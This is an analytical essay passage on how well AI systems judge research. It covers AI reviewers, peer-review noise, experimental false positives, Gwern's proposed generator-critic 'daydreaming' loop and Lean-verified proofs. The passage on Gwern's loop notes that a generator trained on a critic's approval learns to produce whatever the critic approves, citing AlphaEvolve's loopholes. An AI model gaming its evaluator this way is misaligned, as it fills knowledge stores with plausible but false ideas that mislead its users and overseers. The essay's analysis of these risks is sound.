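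The agents also had their drafts reviewed by AI systems, including a copy of the model. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that human reviewers raised later. The evaluation was therefore quite good, but the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of starting again with a better design. This weakness differs from the one Sutton describes, because the agents could get a fair judgement of their work but couldn't use it to produce anything better.

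The reviews are weaker evidence that a model can recognise good research. A reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about both papers, although it wouldn't have found the specific faults that the experts did. Kirgis and colleagues would need to give the AI reviewers the original authors' papers too and see whether they accepted them.

Two papers are also a very small sample. The human reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Stronger models have come out since.

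Anonymous reviewers would have been less biased but not necessarily more reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a leading conference had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers. A developer who submitted many AI-written papers to such a conference could expect some to be accepted by luck.

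In laboratory science, an experiment can show that both the model and the reviewers are wrong. But a positive result doesn't establish a hypothesis as conclusively as a Lean proof establishes a theorem. When true hypotheses are rare, even a fairly reliable experiment can produce more false positives than true ones, just as a fairly accurate judge can. Repeating the experiment would remove most false positives if the errors were independent from one run to the next.

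Repeating an experiment can't correct an error that affects every run, such as a contaminated sample, and a prediction can come true for reasons other than the hypothesis. Experiments also take much longer than running a program. AlphaEvolve can work even if nearly all its candidates fail, but that failure rate would be impractical for a laboratory that needs a month to test each one. The model's ability to rank hypotheses therefore matters most in fields where checks are slow, which are also the fields where it gets the least feedback to learn from.

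### When the evaluator is another model

Where there is no program or affordable experiment to check an idea, developers can ask another model to judge it. Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, proposes running such a system continuously in the background, as an answer to Patel's puzzle about why models that know so much connect so little. The system would repeat three steps:

1. Retrieve two pieces of information at random from a store.
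2. Have a model look for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Have a second model, the critic, score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness, and add the best results to the store.

New ideas would then become material for further combinations. Gwern thinks people may do something similar when their minds wander, which would explain why we sometimes have ideas while thinking about something else. He expects the critic to work because judging an idea is often easier than producing one, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. As a rough upper bound, he suggests that such a system might do 20 times as much background thinking as ordinary work.

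Puns are an easy case, because a pun that makes people laugh has succeeded. A medical hypothesis that sounds novel, coherent and useful may still be false, and none of the critic's three scores measures truth. A million facts give 500 billion pairs, so even a critic that wrongly accepted only one worthless idea in 10,000 would let through about 50 million. Some of these would go into the store, where the model would treat them as facts to combine with others.

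Gwern anticipates part of this problem when he calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and asks whether an outside authority should review the ideas before the system saves them. AlphaEvolve's loopholes show why this is a concern. A generator that learns from a critic's approval will learn to produce whatever the critic approves, which it can do without understanding the subject. The danger is greater when both are copies of the same model, since they will probably rate the same mistakes as plausible.

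The proposal is still useful if its output goes to a stricter test. In mathematics, the critic could choose which conjectures to try to prove in Lean, and a bad choice would waste some computation but would not add a false theorem to the store. For most other subjects, the stricter test would be an expert's review or an experiment, and 50 million candidates would be far too many for either.

A critic can also be too strict. When the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results in OpenAI's October release, the model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). The model's answer doesn't show that the result is wrong. A model that couldn't follow the proof might reject it just because of what it claimed,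 like a model that dismisses every amateur theory.

### Does the model recognise the discovery, or does the system?

A system made up of a model and the proof checker Lean can reliably separate the theorems it has proved from the conjectures it hasn't, which the model alone may be unable to do. Whether the model then deserves credit for a discovery is partly a matter of definition, but some ways of dividing the credit are better than others.

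In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, Goedecke is unimpressed by models that depend on a verifier. He writes that if we attached a random number generator to a program that tests whether numbers are prime, it wouldn't seem fair to say the generator was smart enough to invent new primes.

The comparison is fair for primes because they are common. About one in 90 of the whole numbers with 40 digits is prime, so the generator will soon produce one by chance. A program that typed random symbols would never produce a proof of a hard conjecture, however long it ran. Picking one success out of a thousand attempts supplies only about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. That is far too little to account for a long proof, so most of the proof must have come from the model and the mathematics it had learned. An agent that checks its work with Lean every few lines gets many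 more answers, so Lean's feedback contributes a larger share of the proof.

This gives the model credit for producing the proof, but not for recognising it. Developers could measure how much of the recognition is the model's by asking it, before they run the checker, how likely each proof is to pass. If its estimates were no better than chance, all the recognition would come from Lean, but if they usually matched the verdict, Lean would mostly be confirming the model's own judgements. The test would take little compute, even on thousands of proofs, though it would cover only truth, not novelty or value.

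Scientists depend on outside checks too. An astronomer can't see a distant planet without a telescope, and a mathematician with a long proof will usually wait for referees before feeling sure of it. Einstein gave up his mistaken equations partly because they disagreed with other people's measurements of Mercury's orbit. We still credit him with general relativity, so depending on outside checks isn't enough reason to deny a model credit.

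But scientists usually do more than submit candidates. They choose a question because the answer would matter, know roughly what an instrument's readings mean, and may notice when the instrument is broken. In the work on open problems, people did much of this. Bloom decided which Erdős problems were interesting and checked that many of the Lean statements expressed the intended problems, and OpenAI decided which of its model's results to publish. People also assessed the results. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a person who had proved the result about the Riemann hypothesis would have won an instant Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

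Other researchers may also have a claim to credit for the proof. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem for months, partly with an OpenAI model, and say that OpenAI's proof drew on their unpublished work. The Week's *Proof* reports that OpenAI denies this. Lean can't settle the dispute, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it first.
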